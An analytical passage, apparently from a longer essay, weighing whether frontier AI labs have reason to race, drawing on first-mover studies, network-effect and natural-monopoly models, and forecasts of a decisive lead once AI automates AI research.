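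Their argument about leaks fits companies better than countries. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company revealed little about how o1 worked, but the release showed competitors the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. American labs can also hire each other's researchers and buy similar chips, so ideas should spread between them at least as easily as they spread to China. If a breakthrough mostly shows others what to try, a company gains less of a lead by rushing to make it.

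Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technologies have not leaked. A few countries and companies have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for printing the most advanced chips. These leads rest on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skill that is hard to write down. Frontier labs need ideas that spread easily, but they also need enormous data centres that are hard to replicate. Leaks will do less to narrow the gap between competitors if progress comes to depend mainly on the size of the data centre.

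Alexander asks who "won" electricity, cars and computers. America gained no lasting advantage from electricity, which every developed country now has. Benz and Ford built companies that still matter, but Toyota and Tesla matter as much. This history is much more reassuring about countries than about companies. Alexander notes that Edison, Ford and Gates made fortunes, and a company may well race for one even if the balance of power between countries never changes.

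His contrast between nuclear weapons and stealth bombers applies more easily to AI, since capability comes in degrees and a lab that falls behind still has a model to sell. But in a winner-take-all market, a slightly worse model might hardly sell, so a small gap in capability could still mean a large gap in revenue.

### What happened to companies that came first

Other industries offer some evidence on whether being first is an advantage. In *First-Mover Advantages*, the paper that made the term popular, Lieberman and Montgomery (1988) named three of the four sources of advantage given earlier, leaving out network effects. They also warned that followers can benefit from the pioneer's spending and mistakes, that new technology may give followers another way into the market, and that the pioneer may be slow to respond.

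Early studies mostly found that pioneers did well, with market shares of about 30 percent. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that the data were at fault. One widely used database covered only surviving companies. It relied on them to report whether they had been pioneers, and just over half said they had.

Golder and Tellis instead used articles and books, where possible ones written when each market was new. They studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories and analysed 36 of these in full. For each, they identified the first company to sell the product and the "early leader", the company with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly.

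| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market when studied | 11% | 53% |

Chux sold the first disposable nappies in 1950, but Pampers took over the market after arriving in 1961. MITS sold personal computers before Apple or IBM. On average, early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneer, but five years after in markets that began after the Second World War. In these newer markets, the typical pioneer led for only five years.

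The sample probably favoured pioneers, because Golder and Tellis deliberately included well-known ones and brands that had led for decades. But some of their classifications are disputable. They count 3M as the pioneer in copiers, while Lieberman and Montgomery (2012) argue in *First-mover/pioneer strategies* that Xerox pioneered a separate market for plain-paper copiers. Golder and Tellis also did not measure profits, so some of the failed pioneers may have earned good profits before failing.

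Later research has been inconclusive. *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages* (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016) cites a review in which 54 of 66 tests favoured first movers. But according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, the same review found no advantage once it excluded tests that used market share and some other doubtful methods. Lieberman now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", but that being first is better in some circumstances.

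One finding about profits counts against the ordinary-competition view. Lieberman and Montgomery report that Boulding and Christen found pioneers more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years, and less profitable after that. In the earlier example of a market of 100 spread over ten years, a lead of only about two and a half years was enough to justify racing. But Boulding and Christen used the same database that Golder and Tellis criticised, so their pioneers include many companies that entered early but were not first. Followers have also become faster. Agarwal and Gort found that the average wait before a competitor entered a new market fell from 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

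### How fast the technology and the market move

Suarez and Lanzolla argued in 2005 that a pioneer's prospects depend largely on how fast the technology changes and how fast the market grows, neither of which the pioneer controls. Zawya (2005) published a short version of their article.

Pioneers do best when the market grows slowly and the technology changes slowly. Hoover began selling upright vacuum cleaners in 1908, and by 1930 fewer than 5 percent of households had one, so the company had decades to build its position. If the market grows quickly but the technology barely changes, a pioneer with enough resources can still keep its position. Sony had about 48 percent of the personal-stereo market ten years after it launched the Walkman. If the technology changes quickly but the market grows slowly, the pioneer faces years of losses while better products appear. When both change quickly,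 first movers are "highly vulnerable". Netscape sold the first commercial web browser and briefly made its shareholders rich before Microsoft overtook it.

Gomez and colleagues tested the idea on 65 mobile phone operators in 19 European markets between 1998 and 2008. The industry grew by more than 30 percent a year on average, and the operators moved from second- to third-generation networks. The change in technology reduced the pioneers' advantage in market share and profit, and market growth also reduced their advantage in market share.

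Frontier AI belongs in the fast-moving category for both its technology and its market. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) for its o3 model and $1.25 for GPT-5, a more capable model released within months. Goldstein and Salib cite reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026 and that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by March, roughly twice its revenue for 2025. By Suarez and Lanzolla's test, today's leaders should expect to lose their positions.

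*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* (Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra, 2002) found that pioneers do worse where customers care most about quality and where later entrants can use better technology, but better where customers want variety. Most buyers agree that a more capable model is better, which should help followers. But Goldstein and Salib also argue that people choose models partly by taste. If so, several labs can survive, though the early ones may find it easier to keep their customers.

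### Reasons to race anyway

Golder and Tellis did find four pioneers that kept their markets: Crisco in vegetable shortening, Coca-Cola in cola, RCA in colour television and Bell in telephones. They thought only Crisco clearly owed its position to being first. Bell, for example, had to pay Western Union 20 percent of its revenue for 17 years to settle a patent dispute.

Samsung is a more worrying example for the ordinary-competition view, because memory chips, like AI models, come in generations. Lieberman and Montgomery describe how the company earned high profits at the start of each generation, when it had few competitors, and used them to be first to the next. Each lead was temporary, but together they kept Samsung ahead. A frontier lab could try the same thing by using the profits from one model to train the next, provided it earns them before competitors catch up.

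A further difficulty is that although Golder and Tellis's pioneers mostly lost, the companies that led when their markets took off often stayed in front for decades. In a list that Golder and Tellis reproduce from the magazine *Advertising Age*, 19 of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923 still led them in 1983. AI's market is taking off now, so a lab could accept all the first-mover research and still race to be the early leader. The pattern may not hold for AI, though, because many of those brands sold products like soup and soap, whose technology changed slowly.

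Companies may also race for a temporary prize. In the example of a market worth 10 a year, suppose the faster company takes nine tenths of it for six months before its rival catches up. The prize spread is then 4, and half of that is 2, well below the 10 that speed costs. If the market is ten times as large and speed still costs 10, half the spread is 20 and both companies race. A six-month lead in a very large market can be worth more than a permanent lead in a small one. Goldstein and Salib's own account of temporary profits, in which labs must keep innovating because followers keep catching up, could describe a series of short races.

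Goldstein and Salib do not try to show that the labs are not racing. They treat the danger from advanced AI as separate from the question of monopoly, and say they are very sympathetic to people who worry about that danger. If labs and investors expected the thin margins of the 2045 scenario, it would be hard to explain the hundreds of billions of dollars that they say investors are putting into research and development. Those investors may be wrong, but an expected prize can be enough to start a race, as with the scientists studying proteins.

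Defenders of the ordinary-competition view can reply that high spending and fast releases do not amount to a race unless companies also give up something they value. Arbel and Tokson think developers under normal commercial pressure would still take time to test their models and add safeguards, if only to avoid being sued. This is plausible when a victim can trace the harm to a particular lab, but less convincing for a disaster so large that no lab could pay for the damage.

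Alexander's exception for self-improving AI depends on very fast gains, such as a system going from slightly above human ability to vastly beyond it overnight. He was sceptical that this would happen with current methods, because computing power is often the limiting resource, but he wrote this before GPT-5 was released. Arbel and Tokson make a similar exception and give similar reasons for doubt. Improvements usually become harder to find, and self-improving systems would still need chips and electricity. They argue that unless the gains grew exponentially, competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves.

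## The view that the market will settle on one or two companies

Followers may be able to match the leading lab's model cheaply and still fail to win its customers. Some economists expect the AI market to tip toward one or two companies, which would then keep most of the revenue for years. If they are right, first place would pay much more than second and the lead would last, which would meet the first two conditions for a race.

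Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s. In many of those markets, a pioneer soon faced many entrants, and the competitors lost money for years. Eventually most gave up, and the one or few that remained began to earn the monopoly profits that had attracted the entrants in the first place. If AI follows the same course, fierce competition between labs could be an early stage of monopoly.

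Korinek and Vipra trace the platforms' history to economies of scale and scope, network effects, data from users, and users' reluctance to switch. They treat control of chips, cloud computing and distribution as a separate danger.

### How a market tips

In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) distinguish direct network effects, such as those of telephones, from indirect ones. Computers have indirect effects because a computer is more useful when more people own the same type and developers therefore write more software for it.

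A simple model shows how such effects magnify a small advantage. Two products, A and B, sell at the same price. Customers' tastes range evenly from the keenest fans of A to the keenest fans of B, and the keenest fans of either product would each lose t by using the other. A product is worth b more to each customer if everyone uses it than if nobody does. A is also better than B in ways worth q to every customer.

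Place the customers on a line from 0 (A's keenest fans) to 1 (B's). On taste alone, a customer at point x prefers B by t(2x − 1). If A's share of the market is s, its larger network makes it worth b(2s − 1) more than B, and its quality adds q. The customer who is undecided stands at x = s, so

t(2s − 1) = q + b(2s − 1),

which gives

s = 1/2 + q/(2(t − b)).

With t equal to 10, A's share is:

| Network benefit (b) | A is better by 1 | A is better by 3 |
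|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 65% |
| 4 | 58% | 75% |
| 8 | 75% | 100% |

In the last case the formula gives 125 percent, so A takes the whole market. Even the customer who most prefers B switches to A, because A's quality and network are together worth 11 more than B's, and that preference is worth only 10.

The middle column shows how a network effect can start a race. Suppose that going fast costs 10 in a market of 100, as before, and makes a company's product better by 1. Without a network effect, the split is 55/45 and neither company hurries. With a network benefit of 8, the same improvement produces a split of 75/25. Half the prize spread is then 25, which exceeds the cost of 10, so both companies race.

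Once b exceeds t, two equally good products can no longer share the market for long. Suppose t is 10 and A's share rises by chance from 50 to 51 percent. A's larger network then attracts enough customers to support a share b/t points above 50 percent. If b is 4, A can keep a lead of 0.4 points, so the market drifts back towards an even split. If b is 12, the lead grows to 1.2 points, then to 1.44, and so on until A has every customer.

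With a still larger network benefit, the worse product can win. If b is 14 and everyone already uses B, the customer who most prefers A would gain 13 from its better quality and better-suited design but lose 14 by leaving B's network. A company that signs up customers early could therefore keep them even after a rival builds a better product.

Expectations also matter, because customers choose a product partly by guessing how many others will choose it. Katz and Shapiro show that the same products and costs can lead to one seller or to several equal ones, depending on what customers expect. A company therefore benefits just from looking like the future winner. But in their model, one company can have the market to itself only if a customer values the network at least as much as the keenest customer would value the product without one. Telephones easily meet this condition because a telephone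 is useless without a network. Direct network effects are unlikely to produce an AI monopoly, since a chatbot would be useful even if only one person had it.

Chance can also decide the winner, as Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the model. Customers arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and each adoption improves a technology for later customers. Suppose a customer's natural preference is worth 2 and each adoption adds 0.1 to a technology's value. Once A is more than 20 customers ahead, even customers who naturally prefer B choose A, and B never gains another customer. On average, one technology gains a lead that large after about 440 customers.

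Arthur thinks something similar happened to cars. Petrol engines seem to have gained their decisive edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better and large manufacturers adopted them.

Nobody owns the technologies in Arthur's model, so nobody can cut prices to win the first customers. A company that did own one would pay a lot to get those 20 customers ahead. Arthur also describes an exception that matters for AI. If a technology eventually stops improving as more people adopt it, both can survive.

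### High training costs and low running costs

The natural-monopoly argument, which Goldstein and Salib dispute, is based on economies of scale. Suppose that training a model costs 900 and serving each customer costs 1. A lab with 900 customers has an average cost of 2, while a lab with 100 customers has an average cost of 10. The larger lab can charge 5 and make a good profit, but the smaller lab would lose money at that price. There are also economies of scope, because a lab can spread the cost of training one model over many kinds of work, such as planning holidays and checking computer code.

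Frontier AI clearly has large fixed costs, but they don't necessarily leave room for only one company. Suppose customers spend a fixed total S, and each company must pay a fixed cost F to take part. In a standard model of competition between N equal companies, each gets 1/N of the sales and keeps a margin of 1/N on them, so it earns S/N² before paying the fixed cost. Companies enter until that profit just covers F, which gives N = √(S/F).

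| Market (S) | Fixed cost (F) | Companies (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 5 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 400 | 16 | 5 |
| 400 | 100 | 2 |

If the market and the fixed cost both grow fourfold, the number of companies stays at five. Scale economies reduce the number of companies only if the fixed cost grows faster than the market.

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models grew about threefold a year. If fixed costs triple every year while the market only doubles, the number of companies falls from five to about two in four years. If the market also triples every year, all five remain. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs are pushing the industry increasingly towards natural monopoly, but they also expect better models to enlarge the market and say it is unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster.

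Labs also choose how much to spend. Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* distinguishes industries where the cost of entry is roughly fixed, such as the price of one efficient factory, from those where companies can spend more on research or advertising to make their products more attractive. In the second kind, a larger market makes each improvement more profitable, so companies spend more as the market grows. This raises the cost of competing, so growth doesn't make room for new entrants as it otherwise would.

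AI fits this pattern well, because a lab can spend more on training to get a better model and then sell it to everyone. Sutton's argument implies that the number of frontier labs may stay small however large the market becomes, but not that it must fall to one. Several labs could all keep raising their spending without any of them gaining much on the others, and that might still be a race.

### Network effects and data from users

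Korinek and Vipra consider network effects much weaker for AI than for online platforms, since people who use ChatGPT gain little directly when others join. Indirect effects could become more important if developers write mainly for the most popular model, as they once did for the most popular computers, because its users would then have more tools to choose from. In November 2023, OpenAI let customers build their own versions of ChatGPT, and within a year they had made more than 100,000, some connected to other companies' services.

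More users can help a lab build a better model, which then attracts more users. This loop can leave the market with one or two companies only if additional data keeps improving the model substantially.

If every tenfold increase in conversations makes a model better by 1, on the scale used earlier, a lab with 90 percent of users has nine times as many conversations as its rival, and its next model is better than the rival's by 0.95. With t equal to 10 and no other network effect, that wins it only about 55 percent of the market. The lab then collects just 1.2 times as many conversations as its rival, and its following model is hardly better than the rival's. The lead fades because the extra conversations don't improve the model enough to sustain it. This assumes that each model learns only from recent conversations. Learning from old ones too would slow the decline.

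Korinek and Vipra report a similar result from the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the company that is behind if the benefit of extra data falls fast enough. They add that user data are not the main source of improvement in AI models, which is consistent with Goldstein and Salib's doubts about the loop.

### Switching costs

A company that builds software on one lab's model may have to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests before it can use another. Suppose this costs five times what the company would gain each month from a rival's better model. Switching then pays only if the rival stays ahead for more than five months. When labs overtake each other every few months, even a moderate cost can keep customers from switching.

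Frequent changes of leader also give customers a reason to avoid depending on a single company. A business that expects the best model to change twice a year can design its software to work with several from the start. Individuals have less reason to use several because, as Korinek and Vipra point out, a flat monthly subscription discourages them from paying for more than one service.

Companies can influence switching costs. Katz and Shapiro found that companies with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, while those with small networks favour it. Sometimes the smaller company can make its product compatible on its own, as Honeywell did in the 1960s when it wrote a program that let its computers run software made for IBM's. An AI lab can do much the same by accepting requests in the leader's format, so customers do not have to rewrite their software. Switching costs may therefore protect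 a lead for some months, but they are a weak reason to expect one lab to keep the whole market.

### Chips, cloud computing and distribution

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue that followers can learn to build a good model and still be unable to compete. They emphasise "complementary assets", the other things a company needs to turn an invention into a profitable product. For AI, they list computing facilities, the ability to serve many users, training data, safety expertise, influence over the benchmarks used to compare models, and possibly the data loop.

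Azoulay and colleagues use the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023 to show how quickly knowledge spreads. Within a month, outsiders had adapted the model in many ways. By the end of the year, close to 30 percent of the language models from start-ups and academic groups were based on LLaMA or its direct descendants. Azoulay and colleagues still expect a few large companies to dominate, with start-ups mostly limited to building applications. They compare AI with synthetic insulin, where brands and distribution let Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk keep considerable market power for more than two decades after patents on their formulations expired.

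This is a good answer to the argument that leaks will keep the AI market competitive. But Azoulay and colleagues also give a counterexample. Soon after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, academic researchers produced a rival called RoseTTAFold. The training data were mostly public, the computing was affordable, and the users were experts who did not need a polished product. Large companies have a bigger advantage in general-purpose models, which are much more expensive to train and serve.

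In early 2024, Nvidia supplied 98 percent of the graphics chips in data centres, according to an estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite. Google designed its own AI chips, and Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Both companies could also add AI to office software that millions of people already used. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) noted that Microsoft was charging $30 per user per month for its office assistant and that Google planned to charge the same. They saw the matching prices as a possible sign of a duopoly.

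However, a market can be concentrated without being a race. If most people use whichever model comes with their office software, a lab gains little by finishing a better one three months sooner. Winning the market may be worth an enormous amount, but speed has little effect on who wins it, so contest sensitivity is low. Control of distribution could make Google or Microsoft dominant without giving either much reason to cut its testing. Chip scarcity does reward speed, because a company that orders first can leave its rivals short.

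Azoulay and colleagues note that safety work is expensive and can slow development, but that it may help a company win the trust of regulators and the public. To the extent that it does, a lab can protect its market position by being careful.

### From a dominant model to a crowded market

In 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals, Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, with intense competition only among weaker models. They also thought that recent progress might have come more from turning research into products than from better technology. If so, AI would have been a fast-growing market with slow-moving technology by Suarez and Lanzolla's test, and a pioneer with enough money can keep its position in such a market.

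The technology moved faster than Korinek and Vipra expected. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a public ranking based on users' votes. The best model had only a 55 percent chance of winning a comparison with the runner-up, and 58 percent against the best model from the fourth-placed lab. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had updated its model seven times and cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92 percent. It still led in users and revenue, but Korinek and Vipra now called the competition fierce.

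They kept most of their theory, however. In the 2024 paper, they still expect economies of scale to push the market towards concentration, and they suggest that rising costs were already part of the reason some smaller labs had nearly disappeared. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology.

The change of view weakens the case for tipping. In 2023 one lab was ahead, which looked like the start of a monopoly. In 2024 many labs were competing, and that looked like the stage before a monopoly. If both situations fit the theory, neither is good evidence for it. A fall in the number of frontier labs as the cost of staying at the frontier rises would be better evidence. Korinek and Vipra listed four leading labs in 2024, and Goldstein and Salib still counted roughly four in 2026.

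### Getting big fast

A company that expects its market to settle on one or two companies may try to "get big fast" by expanding capacity and cutting prices before its rivals do. It accepts losses in the hope that early customers will lower its costs and attract more customers. Vipra and Korinek saw signs of this strategy in 2023. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for free, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated that each conversation cost a few cents in computing. Google and Anthropic also offered their chatbots for free. A lab is racing if it would stop selling at a loss once its rivals did.

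Low prices can also result from ordinary competition. Korinek and Vipra suggested in 2024 that the leading models were such close substitutes that labs could charge barely more than their running costs. By contrast, a lab that is trying to get big fast plans to recover its losses once its rivals have gone.

The strategy has a poor record when companies misjudge demand. An earlier version of *Getting Big Too Fast* mentions the crash of 2000, when many internet companies failed, as a reason to question the strategy. Economic models commonly assume that companies can foresee demand perfectly and that supply adjusts to it at once. In the published paper, Sterman, Henderson and colleagues (2007) dropped both assumptions and found that expanding aggressively can lead to ruinous overcapacity, even when being larger brings an advantage.

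Suppose a company's sales double every year, from 10 to 20 to 40, and new capacity takes two years to build. If the company expects the trend to continue, it orders enough capacity for sales of 160. If sales level off at 80, half of that capacity stands idle. A rival that expanded more cautiously has a smaller market share but smaller losses, and it may outlast the leader.

The danger is greatest for durable goods, since sales drop once most buyers own the product. AI labs have some protection, because people who use a model keep paying for it. But data centres take a long time to build, and a lab that commits to them years ahead will be in trouble if demand grows more slowly than expected. It may take the risk anyway, because if it waits for certainty and the market tips, it may be unable to win customers back from its rivals.

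## The view that a lead becomes decisive once AI does AI research

A lab could have reason to race even if its customers switch freely and its rivals soon copy every model. Today's market may have no finish line, but some researchers expect one to appear when AI systems can do AI research. The first lab to reach that point might improve its models so quickly that its lead became decisive, meaning rivals could not close it by their own effort.

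Even a small chance of such a prize could start a race. If two companies split a market of 100, with 55 going to the winner and 45 to the loser, neither has reason to go faster at a cost of 10. But if they also see a 1 percent chance that the first to automate its research will win something worth 10,000, that chance is worth 100 and raises the prize spread from 10 to 110. Half of the new spread is 55, which exceeds the cost of 10, so both companies race.

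### From world domination to automated research

The best-known version of this idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom says a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technology and other advantages are great enough for it to achieve "complete world domination". The usual story was that one project's AI would improve itself, leap far ahead of every other system and gain such an advantage.

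Many people found a sudden leap in AI unrealistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who later founded the AI forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, replied in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that gradual progress could also give the leader a decisive advantage. For much of history, he argued, a 30-year lead in technology was not enough to dominate the world, but during the Industrial Revolution it probably was. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than during the Industrial Revolution, he reasoned, a lead of four months to three years might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

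Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a lab has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 30 a year. The lab is three years ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rival finds 300 a year, and the same 90 ideas put the lab less than four months ahead.

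He compares the labs to two identical cars that speed up as they join a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that started three seconds behind stays three seconds behind. If most of a lab's progress comes from public discoveries, which help its rivals equally, its lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo concluded that a lab that produced only a small part of the field's progress would struggle to keep its lead. He still thought a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start could probably gain a decisive advantage.

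The argument therefore depends on how much of the research happens inside one lab. An "intelligence explosion" is a rapid rise in AI capability that begins once AI systems can build better AI systems. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, argues that if AI improved only software, the explosion would by default concentrate power in one country or company, because a lab can improve its software without anyone else's help. The paper also argues that if the explosion depended on better chips and more factories as well, many countries and industries would share the gains.

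The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a race to automate research. A fictional company called OpenBrain trains its models to be especially good at AI research because it wants to beat its American competitors and a Chinese company. The other companies are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's models have many commercial uses, but the company values them mainly because they help it build the next ones.

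### When better models speed up research

A lab that has automated its research can run many copies of a model as researchers. The copies design experiments, write the code and interpret the results. They find better training methods, the lab uses these to train a better model, and copies of that model do the next round of research faster.

This loop does not guarantee accelerating progress, because new ideas may become harder to find. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* defines r as the number of times software capability doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates only if r is greater than one.

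To see why, suppose that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to software capability. Each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling makes the software four times as good, so the lab does twice the work at four times the speed and finishes the next doubling in half the time. If r is 0.5, each doubling makes the software only 1.4 times as good, so the next one takes longer than the last.

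| r | Improvement in software when total research doubles | Time the next doubling of research takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | 2 times | Just as long |
| 2 | 4 times | Half as long |

If r stays at 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take six months, three months, six weeks and so on. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. In practice the lab would reach some limit, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, and researchers disagree about how soon. They also disagree about r itself, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes this disagreement to flawed data and models. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, think there is good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated research, but they are less sure how much it will speed up advances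 in AI capabilities.

Competition can speed up this loop without making it self-sustaining. In the simplest model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), extra effort makes capability rise faster but does not change the threshold for self-sustaining progress. A lab reaches that threshold when each improvement leads to another of the same size, so progress continues indefinitely. If each improvement leads to another only half as large, the total gain levels off at twice the first improvement. Competition could still help a lab reach the threshold by pushing it to hand over more of its research to AI. In one of the paper's scenarios, only the leader of three labs starts at the threshold.

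### How much a six-month lead is worth

A six-month lead that hardly matters today could become a very large lead in capability if progress speeds up, even if it stays six months long. If capability doubles every year, a lab that is six months ahead has models 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. With a doubling every month, the leader's models would be 64 times as capable.

The follower speeds up too, however. If it goes through the same stages six months later, it reaches the leader's present level in six months. The leader stays 64 times ahead only while its capability keeps doubling every month.

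Suppose that two labs start level, the leader begins doubling every month in January, and the follower starts doing the same in July. By July the leader is 64 times ahead. If the leader reaches a limit at the end of December, the follower halves the gap every month and catches up at the end of the following June. The leader is at least eight times ahead for a year of that period.

A follower may take longer to catch up than its lag suggests, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this effect using the AI Futures Project's assumption that a follower four to eight months behind would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. For example, suppose the leader stops 30 steps ahead, and each month the follower makes one step by its own research and copies 13.3 percent of the remaining gap. The follower starts at five steps a month, so it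 is six months behind at that pace, but it copies fewer steps each month and takes 12 months to close the gap.

In that example, copying accounts for 80 percent of the follower's initial progress. This share follows from the assumed lag and catch-up time, and nobody has measured it directly. If it is roughly right, a leader could gain a lot by keeping its methods secret.

To make its lead permanent, the leader has to use the interval to stop its rival from following the same path. It could buy the chips its rival needs, take so many customers that investors abandon the rival, or get the government to restrict the rival. In the extreme case, it could sabotage the rival's systems or seize political power.

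In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander thinks that whoever first had superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would have an advantage over rivals and a strong incentive to use it before they caught up. He compares this to America's position in 1947, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons and the mathematician John von Neumann wanted it to attack the Soviet Union. America did not attack, and the Soviet Union soon had nuclear weapons too.

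### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

A leader might also become unbeatable by growing faster than its rival, without attacking anyone. Sytsma (2026) models this possibility in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND. A country or group of countries has a decisive economic advantage when its lead is self-reinforcing, so that the follower cannot restore the balance by investing more or changing its policies. The term describes a gap in income and, unlike Bostrom's, does not imply the power to conquer.

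The model tracks the gaps between a leading economy and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and the hardware available to run it. If investment responds slowly, the model also tracks a gap in other capital. If investment responds quickly, an economy with twice the other's technology and twice its effective labour from using AI has four times its income.

Better AI encourages wider use, which provides experience that improves the AI and extra income that pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower copies the leader's technology and catches up in using it.

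When there is enough hardware, two equations describe the result. Write x for the technology gap and z for the gap in use, both as logarithms, so that a gap of zero means the economies are equal:

change in x per year = βz − ax

change in z per year = ρx − bz

Here a and b are the rates at which the gaps would close by themselves, β is the strength of learning from use, and ρ is how strongly better technology encourages use. The gaps close if a + b is positive and ab is greater than βρ.

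Suppose both gaps are the same size and each would close by 20 percent a year without the other's effect. If β and ρ are both 0.1, each gap gains 10 percent a year from the other, so it shrinks by 10 percent overall. If β and ρ are both 0.3, each gap gains 30 percent, so it grows by 10 percent overall. At that rate, a twofold lead becomes a fourfold lead in about seven years.

An intelligence explosion corresponds to a negative a, meaning that better technology speeds up its own improvement by more than the follower can make up by copying. The lead then grows regardless of the other gaps. Sytsma also describes two routes that don't require self-improvement.

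One is the "development flywheel" in the second example, where use improves the technology and better technology increases use. It resembles the data loop between users and models that Goldstein and Salib consider weak. In the simulations it seldom leads to dominance by itself, because a shortage of hardware eventually limits the growth in use.

A hardware shortage can protect the leader, although it may also help the follower by holding the leader back. In the "hardware moat", the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, learns more by using them and so earns still more. If investment responds quickly, the lead grows when βμ is greater than a(h − μ), where h is the rate at which the hardware gap would close by itself and μ is how strongly extra income increases investment in hardware.

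If a is 0.1, h is 0.2 and β is 0.3, whether the lead grows depends on μ. When μ is 0.01, which on Sytsma's scale means spending about 1 percent of national income on AI infrastructure, the left side is 0.003 and the right side is 0.019, so the lead fades. When μ is 0.1, or about 10 percent of national income, the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.01, so the lead grows. Sytsma likens this level of spending to wartime mobilisation. Actual spending on cloud computing was a few tenths of a percent of world output in 2025.

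### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. Each run simulated 20 years and gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. The table shows the results when investment responds quickly.

| Head start | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Leader reaches 100 times the follower's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
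| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

With slow investment, 39 to 58 percent of runs reached a hundredfold gap. In runs where the lead grew but stayed below that level, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

The length of the head start had little effect on whether the lead lasted, but longer head starts made extreme gaps more common. If small leads grow by themselves, small differences in speed would strongly affect the outcome of the contest, so rivals have a strong reason to fight over who gets slightly ahead.

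The large share of runs in which the lead grew is weak evidence that a real lead would grow, because it mostly reflects the values Sytsma allowed. The technology gap could close by up to 30 percent a year or reinforce itself by up to 50 percent, with every value in between equally likely. Five eighths of the runs therefore assumed self-reinforcement, which was enough to make the lead grow. The 50 percent limit depends on Sytsma's assumption that a quarter of the leader's software speed-up would survive copying by rivals, and that fraction is itself disputed.

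Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 involved self-reinforcing technology, 80 the hardware moat and two the flywheel. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without self-reinforcement, only 82, or about one in 18, reached that gap. In the simulations, extreme dominance was possible without an intelligence explosion, but unusual.

The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that its owners can control it. It holds the strength of each feedback constant for 20 years, so a growing lead keeps growing. Sytsma notes that if the follower could catch up faster when it was further behind, a gap that grows forever in the model might level off, though possibly at a very high level.

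### From countries to companies

Hardware could protect a company's lead better than a country's. A lab can spend most of its revenue on computing, while a country also has to feed people and run schools. Investors may give a lab more money if it is ahead.

But a company that falls behind in AI can often pay for research from other income, as Google can from advertising. Ideas also probably spread faster between labs than between rival countries. Both make it harder for a company to use its lead to get further ahead.

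Higher productivity also does less for a company's income than for a country's. An economy that can produce four times as much becomes about four times richer, but a lab that can produce four times as much AI work may have to cut its prices to sell it, especially if a rival's model is good enough for most customers. Much of the gain then goes to customers, and the lab has less to invest in hardware. Sytsma's model assumes competitive markets within each economy, so it cannot show how much profit one company would keep.

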